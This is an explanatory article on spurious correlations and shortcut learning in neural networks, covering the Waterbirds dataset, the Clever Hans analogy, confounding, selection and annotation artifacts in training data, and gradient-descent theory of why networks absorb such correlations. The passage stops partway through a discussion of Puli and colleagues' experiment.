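# Spurious correlations in neural networks: how learning from correlations produces false associations and biased decisions

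## What is a spurious correlation, and how does a neural network come to hold one?

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is an association between a feature of the input and the correct answer that holds in the training data but does not hold reliably where people use the model. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) illustrate this in *Invariant Risk Minimization* with a thought experiment about cows and camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture, and most photographs of camels show desert. A neural network trained on such photographs to tell the two animals apart can do very well by sorting green pictures from beige ones, but it then fails on a cow on a beach. The training worked as designed, and the network's answers came to depend on green because green did go with cows in the photographs.

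### How training sets the weights

A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections, each of which has a number called its weight. A unit multiplies each incoming signal by its connection's weight, adds up the results, and passes on the sum after a simple transformation, such as replacing negative sums with zero. The units are arranged in layers. For a photograph, the first layer receives the pixel values, each later layer receives the outputs of the layer before it, and the last layer produces one score per possible answer. The network predicts the answer with the highest score. ResNet50, an image network used in many experiments on this subject, has roughly 25 million weights, and nobody sets them by hand.

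Training sets them. Developers collect examples, each consisting of an input $x$ and a label $y$, the answer they want. A loss function $\ell$ turns each prediction into a number that is small when the network scores the label highly and large when it doesn't. Standard training, which the literature calls empirical risk minimisation, looks for the weights $\theta$ that make the average loss $L$ over all $n$ examples as small as possible. With $\ell_i(\theta)$ standing for the loss on example number $i$, that average is

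$$L(\theta) = \frac{\ell_1(\theta) + \ell_2(\theta) + \dots + \ell_n(\theta)}{n}.$$

For each weight, gradient descent computes whether a slight increase would raise or lower the average loss. It then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this process many thousands of times.

The formula strengthens a connection if doing so lowers the average loss, whether or not the developers intended the network to rely on it. For example, suppose a network sorts waterbirds from landbirds, and one of its units outputs +1 when the picture shows water and −1 when it shows land. If 95% of the images show waterbirds with water or landbirds with land, and the connections to the output start at zero, the first step strengthens this unit's connection to the "waterbird" score in proportion to 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. For a unit that always recognised the bird's shape correctly,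 the figure would be 1.00, so the background unit's connection grows nine tenths as much. If the network can extract backgrounds more easily than shapes, it may not have such a shape unit yet.

Many settings of the weights can fit the examples. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, point out that infinitely many functions fit any fixed training set perfectly, and that developers have limited control over which one the optimisation finds. Some of those functions depend on the animal and others on the grass.

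### Waterbirds

The bird example comes from a real dataset, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* to have a spurious correlation of known strength. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, with the rest on the opposite background.

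This dataset illustrates most of the field's vocabulary. "Correlation" here means broadly that two things tend to vary together, whether or not the relation is linear. The bird's appearance is the core feature, because its relation to the label holds in every setting of interest. The background is the spurious feature, or shortcut. Shortcut learning occurs when a model relies on a shortcut where its developers wanted it to use a core feature. A group is the set of all examples that share one label and one value of the spurious feature, so Waterbirds has four. The background matches the label in the two majority groups but not in the two minority groups.

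The training set has 4,795 images, of which only 56 show waterbirds on land. If those 56 are 5% of the waterbirds, the set has about 1,100 waterbirds, which is under a quarter of its images. *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) reports 1,199 images in the validation set and 5,794 in the test set. In both of these sets, Sagawa and colleagues put half of each kind of bird on water and half on land. The training and test data therefore differ in a known way. Such a difference between the data a model learns from and the data it is later given is called distribution shift.

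In a simplified example with 1,000 images, half show waterbirds and half show landbirds, and 95% of each type appear against their matching background. A classifier that uses only the background labels every bird on water a waterbird and every bird on land a landbird.

| Group | Images, training proportions | Correct | Images, balanced test | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 475 | 475 | 250 | 250 |
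| Landbird on land | 475 | 475 | 250 | 250 |
| Waterbird on land | 25 | 0 | 250 | 0 |
| Landbird on water | 25 | 0 | 250 | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 950 (95%) | 1,000 | 500 (50%) |

The classifier scores 95% without using any information about the birds. On the balanced test, it does no better than chance. Its worst-group accuracy, which is its accuracy on the group it handles worst, is 0% in both columns. Researchers report worst-group accuracy alongside the average because a developer who checks only the average, on new images from the same source, sees 95% and has no reason to suspect a problem.

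Real networks start out close to this caricature and then move away from it. After a single pass through the training images, a ResNet50 that Sagawa and colleagues trained in the standard way scored 93.8% on average and 6.7% on its worst group. (They weight the test average to match the training proportions, so it is comparable to the 95%.) After 300 passes, the network classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, and scored 97.3% on average. It still got only 60.0% right on new images from its worst group. It would have scored near zero there if it hadn't been using the bird, but the background still caused it to misclassify four in ten of those images.

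The exact figures deserve some caution. For standard training on Waterbirds, *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) reports 98.1% accuracy on average, 88.1% with the four groups weighted equally, and 70.7% for the worst group. The worst-group figure is ten points higher than the one Sagawa and colleagues reported. According to *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), the dataset also mislabels three landbird species as waterbirds. These problems are too small to explain a gap of thirty or forty points between average and worst-group accuracy, but they may explain a difference of two or three points between methods.

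### Right for as long as nothing changes

Waterbirds are associated with water in the training images, and may well be in the world too, since ducks spend time on ponds. Whether relying on this association helps a network depends on the images it classifies after training.

Suppose the classifier from the table also has a shape detector that names the bird correctly in 90% of the images in every group. Shape is then more accurate than background on the balanced test (90% against 50%), but less accurate in the training proportions (90% against 95%). Combining the two doesn't help in the training proportions if their mistakes are independent. Only the background is right in 0.95 × 0.10 = 9.5% of all images, and only the detector is right in 0.05 × 0.90 = 4.5%, so the most accurate policy is to follow the background whenever they disagree. As long as new images come from the same source as the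 old ones, the classifier does best by ignoring the bird until the shape detector's accuracy rises above 95%.

Arjovsky and colleagues work out a version with continuous quantities. A cause $X_1$ varies with variance $\sigma^2$. The target $Y$ equals $X_1$ plus noise of the same variance. A third quantity, $X_2$, equals $Y$ plus noise of variance 1, so it is an effect of $Y$, something like a symptom. The best linear prediction from both is

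$$\hat{Y} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2+1}\,X_1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+1}\,X_2.$$

With $\sigma^2 = 10$, the rule gives a weight of 0.09 to the cause and 0.91 to the symptom. Its expected squared error is 0.91, compared with 10 for a prediction from the cause alone. If an outside event sets $X_2$ to a million regardless of $Y$, the prediction jumps to about 909,000, while the rule $\hat{Y} = X_1$ still has an expected squared error of 10.

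A distribution shift can turn a sensible prediction into a bad one, but the classifier can fail on minority groups even without a shift. In the left half of the table, nothing has changed since training, and the classifier still gets all 50 of the minority groups' images wrong. The average hides these errors because those groups make up only 50 of the 1,000 images.

### Clever Hans

Researchers often compare neural networks that rely on spurious correlations to Hans, a horse that appeared to count, add, spell and tell the date, mostly by tapping a hoof. Hans belonged to Wilhelm von Osten, a German schoolteacher. In *Clever Hans* (1907), the psychologist Oskar Pfungst explained how the horse did it.

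Pfungst tested Hans both when the questioner knew the answer and when nobody present did. With number cards, Hans tapped the right number in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner had seen the card, and in 8% of 49 trials when nobody had. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that neither man knew the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 right, but 29 of 31 when they repeated the sums with the answers known. Tests with large blinders showed that Hans relied on sight. He answered correctly 89% of the time when he could see the questioner and 6% of the time when he couldn't.

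Hans's questioners were giving him the answers without knowing it. After asking a question, they leaned forward slightly to watch his hoof, and this made him start tapping. When he reached the right number, they raised their heads with a barely visible jerk, and he stopped. Pfungst confirmed this by giving the signals on purpose. When he asked for 3 plus 4 but stayed bent over until the count reached 14, Hans tapped 14 times.

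Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) open their survey of the field, *The Clever Hans Mirage*, with this story and say that modern machine learning models "are no different". That is about half right. Hans got bread and carrots for correct answers, much as training strengthens whatever lowers the loss, and in his daily life a cue accompanied nearly every correct answer. Nobody could tell his performance from arithmetic until a test separated the cue from the answer, as the trial with 14 taps did and as a photograph of a waterbird in a forest does for a neural network.

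The comparison fails in other ways. Hans could not count at all and had no cue to the answer without the questioner, whereas the ResNet50 after 300 passes has learned a good deal about birds and also relies on backgrounds. A test showing that it uses the background would not show that it uses nothing else. Hans's cue also came from a person who knew the answer and reacted to each tap, while a photograph's background is already there before the network is tested and suggests the wrong label in a fixed share of cases. Because there is no questioner to remove, experimenters have to change the inputs to learn what a network relies on.

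### Three meanings of "bias"

People call these networks biased, but the word has at least three meanings that are easy to confuse. In statistics, bias is systematic error, which means an estimate misses in the same direction every time and collecting more data in the same way will not fix it. The background classifier is biased in this sense because it classifies every waterbird in a forest as a landbird.

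Inductive bias is a learner's built-in preference among rules that fit the data equally well. A learner needs one because infinitely many rules fit the data, and without a preference it would have no basis for predicting a new case. Ye and colleagues give the example of convolutional networks, the family that includes ResNet50, whose design favours local patterns and treats a pattern the same way wherever it appears in the image. This bias suits photographs, but it becomes a problem when the training data are skewed and the preferred rule relies on the background.

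Bias can also mean unfair treatment of people. According to *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026), statistical bias can lead to this when a model uses gender or race as a spurious feature, one that correlates with the label in the training data without causing it, and then makes systematic errors on minority subgroups. Sagawa and colleagues measured a mild case on photographs of celebrities, where the task was to tell blond hair from dark and gender was the spurious feature. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images showed blond men. Standard training gave 94.8% accuracy on average but 41.1% on the worst of the four combinations of hair color and gender.

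Any of the three can occur without the others. A network can mislabel a gull without treating anyone unfairly. A model can also be unfair without relying on a spurious correlation, for instance by accurately predicting, from stable patterns, that people who had fewer chances before will do worse again.

### What makes a correlation spurious

Definitions of "spurious" also vary. In ordinary statistics, a correlation is spurious if two quantities vary together by chance or because a third factor, called a confounder, influences both, rather than because one causes the other. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) applies this meaning to text, where a spurious correlation can arise when some factor is informative about both the words and the label. *Probing the Probes* (2025), a study of networks' internal signals, calls a feature spurious if it predicts a concept without being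 causally necessary for it.

Under the causal definition, some good predictors count as spurious. Bell and Wang give the example of the tides and the brightness of the night. Neither causes the other, since the phase of the moon drives both, but the relation is stable and a model could predict tides from moonlight reasonably well.

Arjovsky and colleagues define the term by stability instead: a correlation is spurious if we do not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. Suppose green pasture appears in 80% of the cow pictures from one country and 90% of those from another. This variation shows that the correlation between pasture and cows is spurious, because what makes the animal a cow is the same in both countries. Later papers formalize this idea in slightly different ways. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*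 (2025) requires the distribution of the core features given the label to stay the same between training and test, while that of the spurious features changes. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) requires the distribution of the label given the core features to stay the same in every environment. One of these requirements on the core features can hold without the other. If waterbirds become rarer but look the same, the first still holds, but the second fails because an ambiguous silhouette is now less likely to be a waterbird.

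Another definition is purely statistical and needs neither causes nor a second environment. *UNMASK* (2026) counts any attribute whose presence changes the probability of a label, $P(Y=y \mid A=a) \neq P(Y=y)$, and then separately checks which of these attributes a trained model uses. Separating the two steps is useful because a correlation can exist in the data without the model relying on it. However, the inequality is a very broad definition of "spurious", since webbed feet satisfy it as well as lakes do.

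*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) examines a similar proposal for language, by Gardner and colleagues, that every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. For example, "pizza" and "amazing" might both correlate with favourable reviews. A reviewer could easily dislike pizza, but would hardly use "amazing" as a complaint. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" usually leaves the verdict unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. A word can also affect the label without correlating with it. If half of all favourable reviews read like "isn't disappointing" and half of all unfavourable ones like "isn't great", then neither the negation nor the adjective predicts anything by itself, yet changing either flips the meaning. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) adds that many features researchers call spurious in language tasks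 do affect the label, so a model that ignored them completely would also be wrong.

In practice, few papers formally establish that a correlation is spurious. Bell and Wang read 287 papers and recorded each one's reasons for objecting to a correlation, often more than one. The reasons were that the correlation fails to generalise (44% of papers), is irrelevant to the task (36%), does harm (28%) or would not be used by a human (18%). Only 12 papers (4%) relied on causality. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness depends on who is judging. This is partly right, because no correlation holds under every conceivable change of conditions, so somebody has to choose which changes count. Once they have chosen, however, whether water still goes with waterbirds under those conditions is a factual question.

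Training data alone can provide only part of that answer. Eisenstein argues that no definition of spuriousness means much without knowledge of the subject, and the stability test shows why. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) notes that comparing environments works only if the spurious correlation varies between them. If 90% of the cows stand on grass in every country where the pictures were taken, the comparison finds no difference, and the method treats grass as a stable feature of cows.

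## How do misleading correlations get into training data?

Sagawa and colleagues put the correlation into Waterbirds on purpose, but in most datasets such correlations arise by accident from how people find, record and label examples. A causal diagram, in which an arrow runs from each cause to its effect, helps distinguish these accidents because two things can correlate in a dataset without any arrow between them.

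### Confounding

Suppose a cancer clinic and a general clinic both contribute photographs of skin lesions to a dataset, each labeled "malignant" or "benign". The clinics use different cameras, and staff at the cancer clinic tend to lay a ruler beside the lesion. In the diagram, one arrow runs from the clinic to the look of the picture (the ruler and the image quality) and another from the clinic to the label, but no arrow connects the ruler to the cancer. The second arrow is there because doctors refer worrying cases to the cancer clinic, so more of its patients turn out to have cancer.

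In a hypothetical example, the developers pool 1,000 pictures from each clinic. Within each clinic, the staff use rulers regardless of the diagnosis.

| Source | Malignant, among pictures with a ruler | Malignant, among pictures without |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer clinic | 420 of 700 (60%) | 180 of 300 (60%) |
| General clinic | 5 of 100 (5%) | 45 of 900 (5%) |
| Both together | 425 of 800 (53%) | 225 of 1,200 (19%) |

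Within either clinic, the presence of a ruler does not help predict cancer. In the pooled data, however, cancer is nearly three times as common in pictures with a ruler. The camera is an even better predictor because it leaves a mark on every picture, while rulers appear in only some. A network that can recognise the camera can separate pictures with a 60% risk of cancer from those with a 5% risk, so cropping out the rulers would not solve the problem.

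*Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* (Pathak, Gupta and Jain, 2026) cites work in which convolutional networks relied on rulers or skin tone, rather than the form of the lesion, to predict cancer. Rulers are fairly common in public skin-lesion data. *Federated generative prompt learning with vision foundation models* groups images from ISIC 2019, a standard skin-lesion dataset, by the artefacts visible in them, and its "ruler" group has 1,158 images.

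A label can correlate with a patient's race or sex because of a more mundane shared cause, such as clinical specialty. In *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025) examined doctors' notes from Johns Hopkins Medicine that annotators had marked for stigmatising language about patients. In two of three tasks, the label was more strongly associated with specialty than with the patient's race or sex. But specialty is itself linked to race and sex. In these notes, every obstetrics and gynaecology patient is female, and about 95% of paediatric patients are Black. If doctors in one specialty write differently, the label will also correlate with race and sex, and a model that only recognises the specialty will treat the groups differently.

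### Datasets stitched together

Developers often build a large dataset by combining smaller ones, and an image's source can then correlate with its label. The skin lesion dataset ISIC 2019 has 25,331 training images. According to *AI Techniques of Dermoscopy Image Analysis*, 10,015 of them come from the HAM10000 collection and measure 600 × 450 pixels, while those from BCN_20000 measure 1024 × 1024. If the two collections contain different shares of malignant lesions, image size predicts the diagnosis.

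Drenkow and colleagues found that details of how a medical image was collected reveal a little about its label. They scored each recorded attribute on how much it reveals about the label and how well a network can detect it in the image, with 1 as a perfect score. The year of collection scored 0.052 on the first measure and 0.862 on the second, and image height scored 0.050 and 0.887. The patient's age revealed somewhat less about the label (0.035) and was much harder to detect (0.112). Image height and width probably reflect which camera or clinic produced the image. The networks could recover both even after every image had been resized and cropped to the same dimensions, so making the files uniform does not remove the evidence of their origin. These scores show that the data contain a potential shortcut, but not that any particular model uses it.

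Chest X-ray collections carry the same hazard when a hospital's marker appears in the frame.

### Selection

Selection creates a correlation between two unrelated traits when both influence whether a case gets into the dataset.

The way a dataset is collected can create a correlation between unrelated traits. Suppose two unrelated traits are each present in half of a group of 1,000 people, so each of the four combinations has 250 people. A collector keeps everyone with at least one trait, which removes the 250 who have neither. Of the 500 remaining people with the second trait, 250 (50%) also have the first. Of the 250 without the second trait, all have the first, because the collector kept nobody who lacked both.

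A network trained on those 750 people to predict the first trait would learn that everyone without the second trait has the first. On the original 1,000, it would be very confident and wrong about all 250 people the collector left out. Even with a less strict filter that let in a fifth of the people with neither trait, 83% of the people in the data without the second trait would still have the first.

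Drenkow and colleagues describe a medical example in which wounds and disease can each kill a patient independently. Among patients who died, those without wounds are more likely to have had the disease, even if wounds and disease are unrelated among patients in general. In a dataset of only fatal cases, the absence of a wound would therefore look like a symptom of the disease. Statisticians call a shared effect of two causes (here, death) a collider.

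Researchers in this field often use "selection bias" more loosely. In *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) apply it to limited data, over-represented groups and sampling noise, none of which requires a collider.

### Labelling

The people who label the data can also create a correlation, and the best-documented case comes from natural language inference. In this task, a system receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise (entailment), definitely not true (contradiction) or possibly true (neutral). The answer depends on how the two sentences relate, so a system shouldn't be able to work it out from only one of them.

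Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, showed that the hypothesis alone was often enough to predict the label. They studied two large datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, whose developers had paid crowdworkers to write the hypotheses. Each worker received a premise, such as a photo caption, and wrote one sentence for each of the three labels, so the worker knew the label before writing the sentence. In the diagram, one arrow runs from the label to the worker's habits and another from those habits to the wording.

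The researchers trained a simple text classifier, which counts words and pairs of neighbouring words, on the hypotheses alone. This test is called a partial-input baseline.

| Test set | Always giving the most common label | Classifier with the hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% |
| MultiNLI, same kinds of text as in training | 35.4% | 53.9% |
| MultiNLI, other kinds of text | 35.2% | 52.3% |

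The clues look like shortcuts taken by people in a hurry. To contradict a caption, workers used "nobody" or "no", or wrote that someone was sleeping, which rules out almost any activity. They also wrote "cat", probably because many of the photographs showed dogs. To write a neutral sentence, they added a purpose or reason that the caption didn't give, which made neutral hypotheses longer. To write an entailed one, they made the caption vaguer, changing a dog to an animal or a beach to "outdoors". Some just deleted words from the caption. In SNLI, 8.8% of the entailed hypotheses use only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

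The instructions may be partly responsible. The SNLI guidelines showed workers an example based on two dogs running through a field. Its entailment sentence described them as "animals outdoors," and its neutral sentence described some puppies running to catch a stick. Gururangan and colleagues suspect that this example primed the workers.

They then tested three of the strongest systems of the time, all trained on full pairs, and split the test questions by whether the hypothesis-only classifier had answered them correctly. The best of the three scored 93.4% on the SNLI questions that the classifier got right and 72.7% on the rest. The second figure is about twice what guessing would give, so the system had learned to use the premise, but its overall score of 86.5% overstated how well it did so.

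Deleting the easy examples doesn't reliably help. If developers remove every contradiction that contains "no", the remaining sentences with that word are entailed or neutral, so the word becomes a clue to those labels instead.

Other natural language inference datasets have the same problem as SNLI. According to *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019), Poliak and colleagues found that a hypothesis-only model did better than always guessing the most common label in six of ten such datasets. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers can also predict the label from the hypothesis alone when language models, rather than crowdworkers, write the hypotheses. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses did much better on other models' hypotheses than on SNLI, which suggests that the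 language models produce similar patterns.

### Chance

Some correlations arise by chance, with no causal connection behind them. Suppose a training set has 20 photographs, ten of each of two animals, and a detail such as a bright upper left corner appears at random in half of all pictures. The chance that the detail matches the label in at least 15 of the 20 is about 2%. But a photograph has a great many such details, and out of 1,000 independent ones, about 21 would match that well by luck. With 200 photographs, the chance that any of the 1,000 matches in at least three quarters of them is negligible.

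More data can thus remove coincidental correlations, as long as it adds examples to the groups that have few. In Waterbirds, only 56 training images show waterbirds on land, so accidental details can easily distinguish them from the other images, no matter how many others there are.

### Should any single word predict the label?

Collecting more data does much less to remove correlations that come from the habits of the people collecting it. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) explain this mathematically in *Competency Problems*. Their explanation is part of the argument that Eisenstein examined with his "pizza" and "amazing" reviews.

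"Competency Problems: On Finding and Removing Artifacts in Language Data" argues that the meaning of a sentence lies in how its words combine. A competent speaker knows that "amazing" can appear in a complaint, through negation or sarcasm, and wouldn't judge a review by that word alone. If the word predicts the label anyway, that reflects how people happened to write or choose the examples, and a model that uses it has learned their habits instead of how language works. The paper concludes that in a proper two-label test of understanding, each label should have a probability of exactly one half given any single word. It calls a task that meets this condition a competency problem.

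To model human habits, they imagine a collector who draws examples from such a balanced source but discards an example with probability $r$ whenever it contains a certain word and has the negative label. Of the examples with that word, all the positive ones survive and a share $1-r$ of the negative ones. The proportion of positives among the survivors is

$$P(\text{positive} \mid \text{word}) = \frac{1}{1 + (1-r)} = \frac{1}{2-r}.$$

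With $r = 0.5$ this proportion is 67%. The formula does not include the number of examples, so collecting more of them in the same way does not change the proportion. It only makes the skew easier to distinguish from chance. With $r = 0.1$ the proportion is 52.6%, which is hard to detect after 100 occurrences of the word because chance alone often produces anything from 40% to 60%. After 10,000 occurrences, the range expected from chance is about 49% to 51%, and 52.6% falls clearly outside it.

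Hiring more annotators helps only partly, because it averages out their individual quirks but not the habits they share, such as those they pick up from the same example in the guidelines.

In SNLI, Gardner and colleagues found a very large number of words that had a statistically significant correlation with one label, including ordinary words such as "for" and "there". They then gave a trained language model single words as its entire input. On average, the probability the model assigned to entailment was 14.7 percentage points higher for the 50 words most correlated with that label than for the 50 least correlated. The difference was 12.5 points for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. One-word inputs are unnatural, as the researchers acknowledge, so the effect may differ in real sentences.

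The main objection is that many single words, such as "amazing", predict the label for good reasons and will presumably continue to. Gardner and colleagues concede that a system meant to sort real reviews should use this correlation, and that it misleads only if the aim is to test understanding. They also concede that grammar makes some cues nearly decisive. For example, a phrase beginning with "of" almost never attaches to the verb "have". They call their choice of the single word as the unit somewhat arbitrary. If the rule that single words mustn't predict the label is extended to pairs and then triples, it is hard to say where to stop before the whole sentence.

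The objection shows that not all such correlations are spurious, if "spurious" means that they fail where people use the model. The argument is much stronger for natural language inference, because the label describes a relation between two sentences, and the word "cat" in one of them should not be enough to determine it.

### Why a test set from the same collection doesn't help

Developers usually test a model on examples set aside at random before training. Pathak and colleagues point out that such a split preserves the same biases in the training and test sets. If the two clinics' 2,000 photographs are divided at random, rulers go with cancer about as strongly in the test half as in the training half, so relying on rulers improves the network's accuracy in both. The hypothesis-only classifier's 67% on SNLI was a test score, on hypotheses produced by the same procedure as the training ones.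 When the correlation comes from selection, the test set contains none of the 250 people the network gets wrong, so those errors don't appear in the test results.

Correlations that arise by chance are a partial exception. If a coincidence occurs only in the training half of the data, the model's score drops on the test half. But if a bright corner happens to match the label in 30 of 40 photographs, a random split will leave about 15 matches in each half of 20, so the coincidence will also hold in the test half. Detecting it requires photographs from outside those 40.

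## Why does training absorb a misleading correlation when a reliable feature is present?

Sometimes the spurious feature carries information that the core feature lacks. The shape detector that was right 90% of the time, next to a background that was right 95% of the time, was a case of this. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, give a continuous version. The label $y$ is +1 or −1, and each of two features equals the label plus bell-curve noise, with standard deviations $\sigma_c$ for the core feature and $\sigma_s$ for the spurious one. The best predictor on the training data adds the two features, each divided by its noise variance:

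$$\hat{y} = \text{sign}\left(\frac{x_c}{\sigma_c^2} + \frac{x_s}{\sigma_s^2}\right).$$

If the noise in the core feature has standard deviation $\sigma_c = 1$ and the noise in the spurious feature has $\sigma_s = 2$, the core feature alone gives the right label 84.1% of the time, and the two features together give it 86.8%. Training that lowers the average error will therefore use both. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related trade-off for regression, in which relying on the spurious feature can lower the error on new data from the same source.

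This explanation no longer holds when the core feature has very little noise. As $\sigma_c$ approaches zero, the core term dominates, and the best predictor ignores the spurious feature. The Waterbirds dataset is close to that limit because the bird's body determines the label in nearly every picture. Yet standard training produced a network that misclassified four in ten waterbirds on land.

### The first step of training

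To find out why, Nagarajan and colleagues designed tasks without the complications that might explain the failure. In these "easy to learn" tasks, the core feature always determines the label and looks the same in training and in use. The spurious feature takes only two values, is independent of the core feature once the label is known, and reaches the classifier as a separate input.

In the simplest such task, the core feature $x_c$ equals the label. The spurious feature $x_s$ has size $B$, and its sign matches the label with probability $p$. The two labels and two signs give four kinds of point, which correspond to the four groups in Waterbirds, with $p = 0.95$.

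A linear classifier computes a score, $w_c x_c + w_s x_s$, and predicts the score's sign. The label times the score is the example's margin, which is positive when the prediction is right and grows with the classifier's confidence. Suppose the loss on each example is $e^{-\text{margin}}$. Gradient descent then moves the weights along the average of $y x$ over the examples, counting each example in proportion to its current loss. At zero weights every margin is 0 and every loss is 1, so all examples count equally. As in the earlier example of the background unit, the core weight then moves in proportion to 1 and the spurious weight in proportion to agreements minus disagreements, now multiplied by the feature's size:

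$$pB - (1-p)B = (2p-1)B.$$

With $p = 0.95$ and $B = 2$, a step of unit size gives weights of 1 and 1.8. A majority example then has a margin of $1 + 1.8 \times 2 = 4.6$, and a minority example has a margin of $1 - 1.8 \times 2 = -2.6$. The classifier gets every minority example wrong after one step, although a perfect feature was available from the start. (The logistic loss, which is more common in practice, gives a step half as long in the same direction.)

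The spurious feature's size $B$ scales both the step and the prediction, so the minority margin after a unit step is $1 - (2p-1)B^2$. At $p = 0.95$ this turns negative when $B$ exceeds about 1.05, so a spurious signal only slightly stronger than the core signal can make the model misclassify the minority.

### Why later training corrects this so slowly

The errors in this example disappear quickly. After the first step, each minority example has a loss of $e^{2.6} \approx 13.5$ and each majority example a loss of about 0.01, so the minority dominates the next step even though it makes up 5% of the data. A second unit step brings the weights to about 1.68 and 0.47 and raises the minority margin to 0.74.

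The spurious weight doesn't go to zero, though. There are 19 majority examples for each minority example, so the two groups' gradients on the spurious weight cancel only when a majority example's loss is one nineteenth of a minority example's. With exponential loss, that requires the majority's margin to be larger by $\ln 19 \approx 2.94$. Only the spurious weight can create this difference in margin, which equals $2Bw_s$, so $w_s$ settles near $2.94/(2B)$ and stays there with further training.

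Relative reliance on the spurious feature can then fall only because the core weight keeps growing, and that growth slows as the losses shrink. Nagarajan and colleagues solve the equations exactly for $B = 1$ and infinitely small steps. After training time $t$ (the number of steps times their size), the majority's margin is $\ln(1 + 2pt)$ and the minority's is $\ln(1 + 2(1-p)t)$. The core weight is half the sum of these margins, and the spurious weight is half their difference.

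| Training time $t$ | Core weight | Spurious weight | Spurious / core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.84 | 1.15 | 0.62 |
| 1,000 | 6.08 | 1.47 | 0.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.99 | 1.47 | 0.11 |

The ratio falls roughly as $1/\ln t$, so halving it requires about the square of the training time. The cause is the imbalance between the numbers of majority and minority examples, which Nagarajan and colleagues call a statistical skew. They prove the same rate for linear classifiers on any of their easy tasks, provided the core feature has the same distribution in both groups. The rate includes a factor that is zero at $p = 0.5$ and grows without limit as $p$ approaches 1.

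The harm from the leftover weight depends on the data. In the table, the classifier labels all four points correctly throughout. At $t = 1{,}000$ it fails only if the spurious feature in new data points to the wrong class and is more than four times as strong as in training. Failures on new examples that resemble the training examples must have another cause.

### Fewer exceptions need smaller weights

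If some linear classifier fits all the data, gradient descent on these losses approaches the maximum-margin classifier as training continues indefinitely. Its boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training example. Equivalently, its weights have the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) of any that give every example a margin of at least 1.

On the four points, the maximum-margin classifier ignores the spurious feature because any weight on it helps one group and hurts the other, so the core weight would have to grow to compensate. In real data, unlike in the four points, some examples show the core feature clearly and others barely show it. Nagarajan and colleagues fitted maximum-margin classifiers to growing samples of handwritten digits and of small photographs, and found that the norm needed to fit a sample grew with the sample's size. They report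 this as an observation, without proof, and suspect that larger samples contain more of the rare, hard cases.

Suppose, for example, that the faintest core feature among the many majority examples has strength 0.2, while the faintest among the few minority examples has strength 1 because the small group has no hard cases by chance. The spurious feature has size 1. A classifier that uses only the core feature needs a weight of $1/0.2 = 5$ to give every example a margin of at least 1. With weights of 1.67 on the core feature and 0.67 on the spurious one, the hardest majority example has a margin of $0.2 \times 1.67 + 0.67 = 1$ and the hardest minority example has a margin of $1.67 - 0.67 = 1$. These weights have a norm of about 1.8, compared with 5 for the core-only classifier. No smaller norm gives every example a margin of at least 1, so this is the maximum-margin classifier. It fits all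 the training data but will misclassify any new minority example whose core feature is weaker than 0.4.

Nagarajan and colleagues call this gap in required norms a geometric skew. Let $\kappa$ be the norm needed to fit only the minority examples with the core feature, divided by the norm needed to fit all examples with it. For $B = 1$, their informal theorem says that the spurious weight of the maximum-margin classifier satisfies

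$$1 - 2\sqrt{\kappa} \;\le\; w_s \;\le\; \frac{1}{\kappa} - 1.$$

In the made-up example, $\kappa = 0.2$ and the bounds are 0.11 and 4, which are far apart compared with the true value of 0.67. The bounds are more informative at the extremes. As the minority shrinks, $\kappa$ falls towards 0 and the spurious weight must be close to 1 or higher. Reversing the spurious feature then subtracts about 2 from a margin that may be only 1, and the prediction flips. As the groups become equal in size, $\kappa$ rises towards 1 and the upper bound forces the spurious weight towards zero.

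The same pattern appeared with handwritten digits. The task was to tell the first five digits from the other five, and an added two-valued input stood in for the background. The stronger this input's correlation with the label in training, the worse a maximum-margin classifier did once the correlation was reversed.

### A classifier that memorises the exceptions

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, object that a positive weight on the spurious feature does not necessarily cause errors. In one of their runs, a linear classifier kept some weight on that feature and still classified every test example correctly. The effect on accuracy depends on how large this weight is relative to the weight on the core feature, and on how the classifier handles noise in its inputs.

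Their main experiment has 1,000 training examples with 300 input dimensions. One input is the label itself, a perfect core feature. Another is a spurious feature of size 10 that agrees with the label in 90% of the training examples but only 10% of the test examples. The other 298 are noise. A linear classifier trained in the standard way reached 100% accuracy on the training examples, but even after 50,000 passes through the data it stayed below 40% on the test examples, worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

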